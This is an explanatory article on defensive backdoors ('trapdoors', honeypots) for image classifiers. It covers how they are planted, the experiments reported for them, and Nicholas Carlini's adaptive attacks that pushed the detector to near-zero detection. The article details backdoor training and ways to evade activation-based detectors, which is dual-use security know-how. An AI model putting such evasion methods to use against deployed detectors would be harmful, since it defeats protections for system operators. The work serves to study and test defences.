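# Backdoors as a Defence Against Adversarial Examples: Experiments, Proofs and Risks

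## Adversarial examples, backdoors and the idea of a defensive backdoor

A defensive backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the owner of a machine-learning model trains into it to try to defend against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed very slightly so that the model misclassifies it. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Attackers are normally the ones who use these two weaknesses of neural networks, and researchers mostly study them separately.

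Most of this work concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "lion" or "race car".

### How a small change fools a classifier

Write f for the classifier and x for an image, which the computer holds as a long list of brightness values. An adversarial example is a changed image x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. By convention, x is an image that the model classifies correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) lists the three usual measures of size: the number of altered pixels (L0), the Euclidean distance between the two images (L2), and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞). With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every brightness value in the picture, but none by more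 than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

Pixel distance is a stand-in for how different two images look to a person, which is harder to measure. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that changes the model's label but not a human annotator's, with a limit on how far it can differ from the original as the human perceives them. There is no agreed formula for that perceived distance, so experimenters limit pixel distance instead, setting ε low enough that a person would hardly notice the change.

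An attacker who can see inside the model can find a suitable δ with little guesswork. The attacker first computes the gradient, which lists how much a class's score would rise or fall if each brightness value went up slightly. Engineers use gradients to adjust a network's internal weights during training, but the attacker uses them to adjust the picture instead. The attacker moves every value a small step in the direction that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, brings any change that exceeds the budget back within it, and repeats. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, and a thorough test may run a hundred steps.

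Tiny changes are enough because their small effects on the score add up. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If the score is almost linear near x, shifting every number by ε in its worst direction changes the score by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the slopes, because all 3,072 shifts move the score the same way.

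Carlini and Wagner use a variant that looks for the smallest successful change instead of working inside a fixed budget. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

In this formula, x′ is the changed image, Z(x′)ᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, and t is the class the attacker wants. The first term keeps x′ close to the original. The second term, the loss, falls as the score for t rises relative to the highest other score. It stops falling once t leads by κ, so a larger κ yields a more confident mistake. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker finds it by trial. If a defender adds a check, the attacker can respond by adding a term to the loss for passing it.

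That attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the model should output. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. This is easier, since every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one.

### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the architecture, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between.

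An attacker with only black-box access can still find adversarial examples. One method is to send the model many queries and use the responses to guide the search. Another is to build a substitute model, use its gradients to craft adversarial examples, and try them on the target. This can work because an adversarial example for one model often fools another model trained differently and on different data.

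Knowing the model is different from knowing the defence, and confusing the two has caused problems. A static attacker may have all the model's weights but does not know that a defence exists. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack for it. An oracle attacker is an adaptive attacker who also has the defender's secrets. For a defensive backdoor, these are the exact trigger and the signature, meaning the reference values that the defender compares with suspicious inputs. Carlini and Wagner distinguish similarly between zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries. Their limited-knowledge adversary knows the scheme and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector.

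### How somebody plants a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, someone chooses a trigger, such as a small yellow square, and a target class. They stamp the square on some of the training images, change the labels of those images to the target class, and train the network as usual on the altered and unaltered images together. The network then classifies ordinary images about as well as a clean model, but it assigns nearly any image with the square to the target class.

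This combination makes backdoors hard to notice. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, point out that a test on held-out images cannot expose a backdoor, because none of those images carries the trigger. Their example is a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-framed glasses as the administrator. An attacker can also insert a backdoor without touching the victim's data, through a training service, a downloaded model or a tampered software library.

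Adversarial examples and backdoors both cause wrong labels, but a model becomes vulnerable to adversarial examples through ordinary training, while a backdoor has to be planted deliberately. An attacker finds adversarial examples after training, usually by computing a new δ for each image. With a backdoor, one trigger works on almost any input. Whoever plants the backdoor also chooses what the trigger looks like, whereas δ depends on the model.

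Attackers can sometimes compute a universal adversarial patch, a single perturbation that fools a clean model on many images. Such patches are an intermediate case between ordinary adversarial examples and backdoors, and they help to explain why anyone thought of using a backdoor as a defence. Gao and colleagues liken a universal patch to a "ghost" backdoor that nobody planted. Real triggers usually succeed more often than these patches, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. A planted trigger therefore resembles an unusually strong adversarial perturbation, except that its maker chooses it in advance.

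### Classifying correctly or raising an alarm

A defender can aim for robust classification, which means labelling inputs correctly despite the attack. The main method is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model their correct labels. Robust accuracy measures the result as the share of test images the model still labels correctly under attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench computes it with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks.

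*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best CIFAR-10 model on that leaderboard classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the best model classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.12% under attack at the smaller budget of 4/255. The best undefended models reach 99.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91.0% on unaltered ImageNet images, so robust models are still less accurate when there is no attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports similar CIFAR-10 results with a different architecture, 74.97% under attack and 95.76% without.

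These percentages describe little beyond small changes to ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images built to make a model disagree with another, that model matched individual answers about half the time, which is chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched the same answers about 86% of the time.

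The other aim is detection, in which the defender tries only to notice that something is wrong with an input, so that the system can reject it, and does not try to recover the correct label. A detector typically computes a suspicion score for each input and flags those that score above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

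Accuracy alone does not show this trade-off. Carlini and Wagner observe that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags a harmless image, or worthless if it catches attacks by also flagging a great many natural images. They ask researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the full curve relating the two rates. The area under that curve, the AUC, summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

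Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% will flag 950 of the 1,000 attacks in a million inputs. It will also flag 49,950 harmless inputs, so fewer than one in fifty flagged inputs will be an attack.

### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

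By 2017 most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and researchers had turned to detection, which looked easier. They searched for properties that distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers.

They began with a strong attack that was not designed to evade any detector. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers had believed. When they then tailored an attack to each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

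One of the detectors added an extra class, "adversarial", to the classifier, which was trained to put attacked images there. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the detector caught 98.5% of the attacks by an adversary who did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the defended model, including the extra class. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10%.

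The hardest of the ten detectors to defeat ran each image through the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and flagged images on which the predictions varied too much. Against an uninformed attacker, it caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of those made by the first attack tailored to it. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to their loss function, which varied over such a wide range that no constant c could balance it. They replaced it with an average over many fixed versions of the randomised network, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as before, but people still could not see them.

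Anyone who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a working defence. Tests with static attackers are therefore weak evidence, and even a test with adaptive attackers is only as good as the effort that went into the attack. Standard attack suites have the same limit, so the robust accuracy they produce is best read as an upper estimate. For one model on CIFAR-100, a version of the small-photograph task with 100 classes, RobustBench lists 44.78% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but a best-known figure of 42.25%, because another attack made the model misclassify more images.

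### Two uses for a planted weakness

Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from natural images. A defender might therefore try to give adversarial examples such a property by planting a backdoor. The defender then knows about a weakness before any attack takes place, an advantage that the ten detectors lacked.

One design uses the backdoor as bait. The defender trains the network so that the trigger is a very easy way to reach a wrong label. An attacker's gradient search for a wrong label may therefore drift towards the trigger without the attacker knowing. The resulting adversarial example will then produce internal activations similar to those of a triggered image, which the defender can recognise. Shan and colleagues built the best-known version in 2020 and called the planted weakness a trapdoor. Gao and colleagues, reviewing the field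 in the same year, describe the approach as a honeypot, the security term for a decoy meant to attract intruders.

In the other design, the defender adds a pattern, called a protective trigger, to each incoming image before the model classifies it, to make the label harder to change. NIST notes that a backdoor attack requires control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. The model's owner already has this control, which an intruder would find hard to get.

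The two designs need different metrics. Bait produces a detector, which should be judged by its true and false positive rates. A protective trigger is supposed to keep the label correct, so it should be judged by robust accuracy.

The harder question for both is whether the defence holds against an informed attacker. The record of 2017 gives reason for doubt. But a defensive backdoor has a secret trigger, which an attacker who knows the whole method may still not know. It is unclear how much protection this secrecy gives, since training encodes the trigger's effect in the weights, which a white-box attacker has.

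In cryptography, designers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. NIST finds no comparable information-theoretic proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and describes most defences as empirical, adopted because they appear to work. A defender who plants a defensive backdoor knows exactly what the weakness is, which provides a definite starting point for a proof.

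## How the trapdoor defence works and what its designers measured

The best-known defensive backdoor came from a team based mainly at the University of Chicago. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020), Shan, Wenger and colleagues inferred from the many broken defences that it may be impossible in practice to stop attackers from computing adversarial examples. They tried instead to influence which adversarial examples an attacker finds, using the trapdoor as bait.

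Against attackers who did not know about the trapdoor, the method caught at least 94% of attacks while flagging 5% of harmless images. However, Nicholas Carlini attacked the basic design before the conference version appeared. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that this attack cut the detection rate to 0%, even with 10% of harmless images flagged and the original limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel.

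### What the attacker has and lacks

Shan and colleagues gave the attacker the trained model's full architecture and weights, but withheld the training images and the detector, which the defender runs separately to filter incoming inputs. The attacker can therefore compute gradients as well as the defender can, but cannot check in advance whether the detector will flag an adversarial example. If the detector leaks, the defender can replace both it and the trapdoor, which requires retraining the model because the trapdoor is part of the weights.

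Besides static and oracle attackers, the designers describe a "skilled" adaptive attacker, who knows that the model contains trapdoors and that the filter examines internal activations, but doesn't know what the trigger looks like. The main experiments used only static attackers.

### Planting the trapdoor

To protect a class t, the defender makes a trigger and blends it into copies of the training images. Each brightness value changes according to

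x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

where x is the original value, δ is the trigger's value at the same place, and m is the mask, which sets how much of the original the trigger replaces. With m = 0 the pixel keeps its value, and with m = 1 the trigger overwrites it. Shan and colleagues used 0 everywhere outside the trigger and a small constant κ, the mask ratio, inside it. They normally set κ to 0.1. (The confidence margin in Carlini and Wagner's attack has the same letter but is unrelated.)

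Suppose a pixel has the value 200 and the trigger's value there is 0. The new value is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 0 = 180, so the pixel gets 20 levels darker. The change is always a tenth of the difference between trigger and image, so the same trigger alters different images by different amounts. The largest possible change is 25.5 levels, which happens when a black pixel meets a white part of the trigger or the reverse. The trigger is so faint that Shan and colleagues raised the mask ratio to 1.0 to make it visible in an illustration.

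To protect a single class, the designers used a trigger made of a 6 × 6 pixel square of random noise in the bottom right corner of the image. To protect every class, they gave each one its own trigger, made of five 3 × 3 pixel squares scattered over the image. On the high-resolution face photographs, the squares were 21 pixels wide. The position and brightness of the squares varied from class to class, because the detector works only if different triggers produce different activations.

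The defender labels every image that carries the trigger for class t as t, and trains the network to minimise

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · ℓ(f(x′), t)

Here ℓ is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the network gives the stated label a high score. The first term trains the network to give an unaltered image its correct label y. The second trains it to give the label t to the same image with the trigger blended in, and λ sets the weight of this term. When the defence protects every class, the second term becomes a sum over the triggers of every class except the image's own.

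The designers took this method from the literature on malicious backdoors, where it is standard. To check that the triggers had been planted well, they measured accuracy on ordinary images, which should stay the same, and the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the trigger's class. That share was at least 97% in all their models, including a face-recognition network trained on 1,283 triggers at once. They suggest that large networks have enough spare capacity for this.

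The defence required modest extra training. The traffic-sign and face networks needed 30 passes through the data instead of 20, and the other two needed no extra passes. The number of triggered images used in training is less clear, because Shan and colleagues give two sets of figures. Their text gives the ratio of triggered to clean images as 0.1, or 0.01 for faces, but their table of settings lists 0.5 for all four networks. They report that detection failed only when the ratio was very small, for example below 0.03 on traffic signs.

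### The signature and the alarm

After training, the defender needs a record of what the trapdoor does inside the network. Let g(x) be the list of activations just before the softmax layer, the final layer that turns activations into class probabilities. In the networks for digits and traffic signs, this list has 512 numbers. The defender blends the trigger into many images that the network does not already assign to t, computes g for each, and takes the average:

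S = average of g(x′)

This average is the signature. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each photograph and leaves what the triggered images have in common.

When a new input z arrives, the network first classifies it. If the answer is t, the filter compares the input's activations with the signature for t by computing the cosine similarity,

cos(g(z), S) = g(z) · S / (‖g(z)‖ ‖S‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Take a toy network with three neurons and the signature (3, 4, 0). An input with activations (6, 8, 1) has a similarity of 0.995, although its activations are about twice as large, because their proportions are nearly the same. An input with activations (0, 1, 5) scores only 0.16.

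The filter flags the input if the similarity exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender computes how similar known harmless images are to the triggered images and picks a percentile of those values. For a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th percentile. Out of 1,000 harmless images, the filter would then flag the 50 most similar to the triggered images. The defender does not need any examples of attacks, so the threshold is not tuned to a particular attack method.

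Each class has its own signature and threshold, but the filter uses only those of the class the network predicts. A harmless image therefore has only one chance of causing a false alarm, even in a model with 1,283 trapdoors. The harmless images compared with the "stop sign" signature will mostly be real stop signs. These may resemble the signature more than other images do, since the network links both to the same label. A defender should set each threshold using images that the model assigns to that class, to get the intended false positive rate. Shan and colleagues say only that their reference images were known to be benign.

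### Why an attack might end up in the trapdoor

An attacker who wants the label t searches for a small change to the image that lowers the loss for t. This is like walking downhill from the original image across a landscape where each point is a possible image and its height is the loss. Shan and colleagues hypothesise that planting a trapdoor creates a large new valley in this landscape. The valley is close to almost every image, because the trigger works on almost every image, and it is easier to reach than the small natural dips an attacker would otherwise find. A search that follows the slope should therefore tend to end there.

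The trigger's faintness probably helps. A network that learns to change its answer because of a ten-per-cent blend has to become very sensitive to the features the blend produces. The gradient measures this sensitivity, so it should point strongly towards those features even when the attacker has never seen the trigger.

Most of the attacks in the experiments could change each brightness value by at most 8 levels. The trigger changes a value by a tenth of the difference between its own brightness and the image's, so these attacks could copy it exactly only where that difference is 80 levels or less. But they could alter all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, while the trigger's five 3 × 3 squares cover only 135. The largest change they could make is about 443 levels in Euclidean distance, compared with at most 296 for the trigger. This leaves plenty of room to produce similar activations without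 reproducing the squares, which is a good reason for the filter to compare activations rather than pixels.

The direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing networks with and without a trapdoor. Shan and colleagues ran six attacks on a trapdoored traffic-sign network and measured how similar the resulting activations were to the signature. Activations from adversarial images were visibly more similar to it than those from harmless images. When they repeated this on a network without a trapdoor, the two groups no longer differed clearly. The networks for CIFAR-10 and faces showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that planting the trapdoor changed what these attacks found. It cannot show that every attack will produce activations similar to the signature, and the designers say their theorems do not prove this either.

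In *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020) observed that a region of wrong answers near an image does not guarantee that an attack will move towards it. They constructed a model that arguably satisfies the training goals for a trapdoor but does not draw attacks in. It combines a classifier with a watermark decoder, which is a network that detects hidden patterns. The decoder's weight in the mixture depends on how strongly the pattern is present, so an image without the pattern presumably gives the attacker hardly any slope to follow. The training loss measures whether triggered images get the label t, but not how the model treats images between an ordinary one and a triggered one.

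Zhang and colleagues define an attractor as a point towards which nearby gradients lead. Their own design scatters attractors over the whole input space by adding the decoder's outputs to the classifier's scores. Each class is tied to one hidden pattern, so an attack that raises the score for a class also tends to strengthen its pattern, which the defender can detect. On CIFAR-10 this cut the success rate of DeepFool, an attack that searches for very small perturbations, to 1.9%. An attacker with the weights could separate the decoder from the classifier, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a step that merges the two networks to make this harder.

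### The experiments of 2020

Shan and colleagues tested trapdoors on four tasks: recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), 43 kinds of German traffic sign (GTSRB), the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the faces of 1,283 people from YouTube videos. They used six existing attacks, always aiming for a chosen label, including projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW), both mentioned earlier. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step instead of many small ones. Elastic Net is a variant of CW that measures the size of the change differently.

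The last two attacks, BPDA and SPSA, are designed to get around defences that hide the gradient. BPDA replaces any step of the model that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation, and SPSA estimates the gradient from small random changes to the input. PGD and BPDA each ran for 100 steps, and CW and Elastic Net for up to 1,000. With the filter switched off, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as on networks without trapdoors. The trapdoor therefore gave no protection without the filter.

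When the defence protected one class at a time, the filter caught at least 93.8% of attacks on average at a 5% false positive rate, and the AUC was above 0.98 for every attack and task. The results below are for all classes protected at once, also at a 5% false positive rate.

| Attack | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | YouTube Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 96.8% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| Elastic Net | 98.6% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 98.2% |
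| PGD | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| BPDA | 100% | 97.6% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| SPSA | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 96.3% |
| FGSM | 94.1% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 94.8% |

At a stricter false positive rate of 2%, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%. Protecting every class worked slightly less well than protecting one, and the designers suspect this is because trapdoors interfere with one another when a model contains many of them.

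Adding trapdoors lowered accuracy on ordinary images by one percentage point or less. It fell from 99.2% to 98.6% on MNIST, from 97.3% to 96.3% on traffic signs, from 87.3% to 86.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.4% to 98.8% on faces. These figures don't account for harmless images that the filter rejects. A system that rejects 5% of harmless images loses more to these false alarms than to the trapdoors. If the false alarms are spread evenly across correctly and wrongly classified images, the CIFAR-10 system accepts and correctly labels about 82.6% of ordinary images.

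The choice of layer for the signature made little difference. On the traffic-sign network, any layer after the first two gave a detection rate above 96% against the CW attack, and so did random sets of about 900 neurons from those layers. The designers later relied on this flexibility when they varied the signature to try to repair the defence.

The six attacks are less varied than they appear. BPDA helps an attacker only if some part of the model blocks the gradient, and nothing in these trapdoored networks does. In this setting it is close to PGD, on which it is built, and the two detection rates differ by at most 2.5 points. CW and Elastic Net are also closely related. All six attacks search only for a small change that produces the wrong label, and none is designed to keep the activations away from any particular pattern, including the trapdoor's.

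The CIFAR-10 network was also weak by present standards, since the best undefended models now classify more than 99% of those images correctly. The 2020 experiments do not show whether trapdoors would draw attacks as reliably in much larger and more accurate networks.

### Three other detectors under the same attacks

Shan and colleagues ran the same attacks against three earlier detectors. Feature squeezing smooths the image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. MagNet combines a detector with a component meant to turn adversarial images back into harmless ones. LID, or local intrinsic dimensionality, measures a property of the network's internal activations that often differs between harmless and adversarial inputs. The table gives the average detection rate over the six attacks.

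| Task | Feature squeezing | MagNet | LID | Trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| GTSRB | 80% | 95% | 90% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 93% | 90% | 97% |
| YouTube Face | 80% | 95% | 85% | 98% |

The feature-squeezing average for traffic signs is the mean of the six published rates, which does not match the 90% in the original table. MagNet's false positive rate ranged from 4.7% to 7.9%, while the other methods were all at 5%, so MagNet had a slight advantage on three of the four tasks.

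Trapdoors had the highest average detection rate on each of the four tasks. Feature squeezing caught more CW and Elastic Net attacks than trapdoors did on every task, and MagNet caught more FGSM attacks. But only trapdoors did well against every attack, never catching less than 94%. Feature squeezing caught only 33% of FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10, and LID caught only 67% of BPDA attacks on traffic signs.

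The gap was widest for high-confidence attacks, which continue after the label changes until the wrong class has a clear lead. When the designers raised CW's confidence setting from 0 to 50, LID's detection rate dropped below 2% on all four tasks. Trapdoors still caught 97% to 100% of attacks, and caught all of them once the setting was above 80. This fits the idea of a valley, since an attacker who needs a very low loss has to go to the bottom of it.

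Rankings like these depend heavily on which attacks the experimenters choose. Zhang and colleagues tested the same three rival detectors on CIFAR-10 with DeepFool, and the attack still succeeded 78.5% of the time against MagNet, 90.8% against LID and 98.5% against feature squeezing. These results are much worse than the detectors' averages in the table. Zhang and colleagues were also promoting their own defence, and in both papers the attacks in these comparisons were not designed to evade the detectors.

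### False alarms when attacks are rare

The main results use a false positive rate of 5%, whereas Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report results at 1%. When attacks are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of flags. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial and the filter detects 95% of attacks, then in a million inputs it flags 95 attacks and 49,995 harmless images, so about one flag in 500 is a real attack.

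Even with a stricter threshold that gives a false positive rate of 2%, only about one flag in 230 is real at the lowest reported detection rate of 88.3%. To make half of the flags real, the defender would need a false positive rate near 0.01% with hardly any loss of detection. Testing such a threshold properly would take far more than the 10,000 harmless images in the MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set, because only about one of them would be flagged.

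How much this matters depends on what the system does with a flag. One needless request in twenty is tolerable if a website only asks the user to upload another photograph. A car that rejected one traffic sign in twenty would need another way to read those signs. If people have to investigate each flag, they will spend nearly all their time on harmless images.

### HoneyModels, a variant that looks at pixels

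*HoneyModels* (Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) builds on the idea with a different trigger and detector. A secret random key determines the watermark, which is a set of pixels and a value for each. The defender adds the watermark to part of the training data and gives each marked image a randomly chosen wrong label. The watermark is therefore a shortcut to wrong answers in general, with no single target class.

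The detector reads the pixels that the key specifies and uses nothing from inside the network. It passes them to a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, which estimates whether they resemble the watermark closely enough to suggest an attack. Unlike the threshold in Shan and colleagues' design, this detector must be trained on examples of attacks. Abdou and colleagues used 1,500 adversarial images, 500 each from CW, PGD and JSMA (an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels). Their attacker is static because it has the model's weights but knows neither the key nor that the model is a HoneyModel.

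They summarise their result as detecting up to 69.5% of adversaries, but their detailed results show that 69.5% is the detector's overall accuracy on MNIST, counting harmless and adversarial images together. On MNIST, it flags 54.0% of adversarial images and 14.1% of harmless ones. On CIFAR-10, it flags 50.5% of adversarial images and 37.8% of harmless ones, for an accuracy of 56.3%. These figures fit a test with equal numbers of harmless and adversarial images, where guessing would score 50%.

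The detector did well in one case, catching every PGD attack on MNIST with 4.9% false positives. But those attacks could change each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 of 255 levels, which leaves much more room to reproduce a watermark than the 8 levels in Shan and colleagues' tests. CW, which keeps its changes small, left the faintest traces. On CIFAR-10 the detector flagged 18.9% of CW attacks and 76.6% of harmless images, which is worse than random guessing.

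HoneyModels probably performed worse in part because it checks pixels, which an attack does not need to copy, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Abdou and colleagues used random wrong labels, trained their MNIST network for one pass through the data, and limited PGD and CW to five steps.

They also tested whether an attacker could notice the watermark by comparing adversarial images from a HoneyModel with those from an ordinary model. They compared samples of 50 images using a standard statistical measure of the difference between two sets, and the two kinds mostly overlapped, which is some evidence that the watermark is hard to spot this way. But the low detection rates suggest that the watermark often barely showed up in adversarial images, which would also make it hard for the defender to detect.

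### Replications and later work

There seems to be no independent replication of the 2020 results from 2025 or 2026, and no direct successor for image classifiers. The entry on trapdoors in the 2025 survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeats the designers' claims of high detection accuracy but adds no measurements. The code that Shan and colleagues released covers only MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the PGD and CW attacks. Checking the results for traffic signs or faces would require rebuilding those experiments from the paper, whose text and tables disagree on some settings.

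Recent work on honeypots in machine learning mostly deals with threats other than adversarial examples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) proposes a decoy branch that absorbs a malicious backdoor during training, so that the defender can cut off the branch afterwards. *Let Them Steal* (2026) is about attackers who copy a language model by querying it. It lists Shan and colleagues' trapdoors among earlier defences against copying, although Shan and colleagues designed them to catch adversarial examples.

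## Experiments with attackers who know about the trapdoor

Shan and colleagues posted six versions of their trapdoor paper between April 2019 and September 2020. In the November 2019 version, attackers who knew about the defence had little success. The last version adds a section on two attacks by Nicholas Carlini, which Shan and colleagues agreed had broken the basic design.

### The designers' first tests

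An attacker who knows about the trapdoor can try to remove it or avoid it. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) tested both in *Using Honeypots to Catch Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*.

To remove a trapdoor, an attacker might start with a backdoor scanner. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner, looks for labels that are abnormally easy to reach compared with the others, so it fails when more than about 37% of the labels have a backdoor. The trapdoor defence's designers ran it on models with a trapdoor for every label. No label stood out, and the scanner missed all the trapdoors. A model with a single trapdoor presumably lacks this protection.

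An oracle attacker already has the trigger and doesn't need a scanner to find it. The designers let this attacker retrain a copy of the model until the trigger worked only about 2% of the time, down from 99%. Adversarial examples computed on the cleaned copy mostly escaped the filter, which caught 7.42% of them on traffic signs. But they rarely worked on the real model, which gave the attacker's chosen label at most 6.7% of the time. In the final version, Shan and colleagues gave the attacker the original network from before the trapdoor was added, and at most 3% of the attacks carried over to the real model.

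These transfer tests all used targeted attacks, and untargeted ones might have succeeded more often. Some of the failures may also be unrelated to the trapdoor, so it would help to know how often such attacks transfer between two ordinary networks trained separately.

The designers also tested an attacker who copies the model by training a substitute on its answers to queries. The substitute learned the trapdoor too, and the filter caught more than 95% of the attacks computed on the substitute.

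Steering around the trapdoor worked somewhat better. The designers ran three such attacks on the traffic-sign network, all based on the CW attack, with the filter set to flag 5% of harmless images:

| What the attacker did | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped favouring small changes to the image | 100% | 90.3% |
| Searched with steps a thousand times smaller | 97.3% | 80.8% |
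| Used the known trigger to avoid resembling the signature | about 95% | 76.6% |

The first of these attacks made the changes more than ten times as large. The second searched in small steps, which might find one of the model's natural weaknesses before reaching the trapdoor. The designers countered it by increasing the ratio of triggered to clean training images from 10% to 30%, which raised the detection rate against the smallest steps to 92.3%.

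The third attack, the oracle attack, needed changes 6.3 times as large as before. The attacker tried to keep the change small, get the wrong label, and keep the activations unlike those of a triggered image, all at once. The defender made this harder by comparing a random set of neurons each time, so the attacker had to guess which ones would be compared.

The designers concluded that detection stayed above 75% even against very determined attackers. They reasoned that no attacker could know more than the oracle attacker, so they treated its result of 76.6% as a lower bound on the strength of the defence. But they had tried only a few of the attacks that someone with this knowledge could use, so the figure is better read as an upper estimate.

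This mistake was common at the time. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

### Two and a half hours in September 2020

Carlini approached the designers after a conference had accepted their paper, and they gave him their code, which then covered only CIFAR-10. He recorded his screen from the moment he first opened the code.

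Carlini (2020) gives a timeline of his attack in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*. He spent the first 44 minutes setting up and checking that an ordinary attack gave the same results as in the defence's paper. After 72 minutes he had lowered the detector's AUC to 0.40, which is worse than guessing, and after 142 minutes to 0.017. He remarks that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break a published defence.

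His written account describes two attacks. The first used one score that rewarded a wrong label and penalised resemblance to the signature. Carlini capped the change at 8/255 from the start, so he had only these two aims to balance. He took 100 steps, and the AUC fell to 0.46. (This differs a little from the figure in the recording.)

The designers had tried a very similar attack, and Carlini could not explain why theirs had failed. The random neurons in their test may be part of the reason. The attack also needed a careful balance between its two aims. Carlini tuned the weight on the resemblance term by hand and found that 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked. Someone who tried only a few weights could easily have missed one that worked.

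If the weight is too small, the attack keeps raising the model's confidence in the wrong label long after the label has changed, and the image still resembles a triggered one. If the weight is too large, the image passes the filter but keeps its correct label. In both cases, the attacker uses up the allowed change to the image on a goal that has already been met.

The second attack avoided this problem by working on one aim at a time. While the model still gave the correct label, each step pushed the image towards a wrong one, but only in directions that did not increase its resemblance to the signature. Once the label was wrong, each step reduced that resemblance. If the label became correct again, the attack went back to changing it.

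This attack produced the 0% detection rate at 10% false positives given earlier, and it lowered the AUC to 0.02. Carlini compares this with an AUC of 0.76 in the designers' own oracle test, but their 76.59% was a detection rate at 5% false positives. The two numbers are therefore not directly comparable, though the attack breaks the defence regardless of that comparison.

An AUC of 0.02 means that, in 98% of pairs of one adversarial and one harmless image, the adversarial image scored as less suspicious. Reversing the test to flag images with unusually low similarity would probably not help for long, because an attacker who learned about the change could stop lowering the similarity once it reached an ordinary value.

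### Why the filter missed these attacks

The filter checks for one known resemblance, so the defence works only if every adversarial example within the attacker's reach resembles the signature.

There is reason to doubt this, because real photographs of class t also get the label t, and the filter has to let most of them through. So there must be many activation patterns that produce the label t without looking like the trapdoor.

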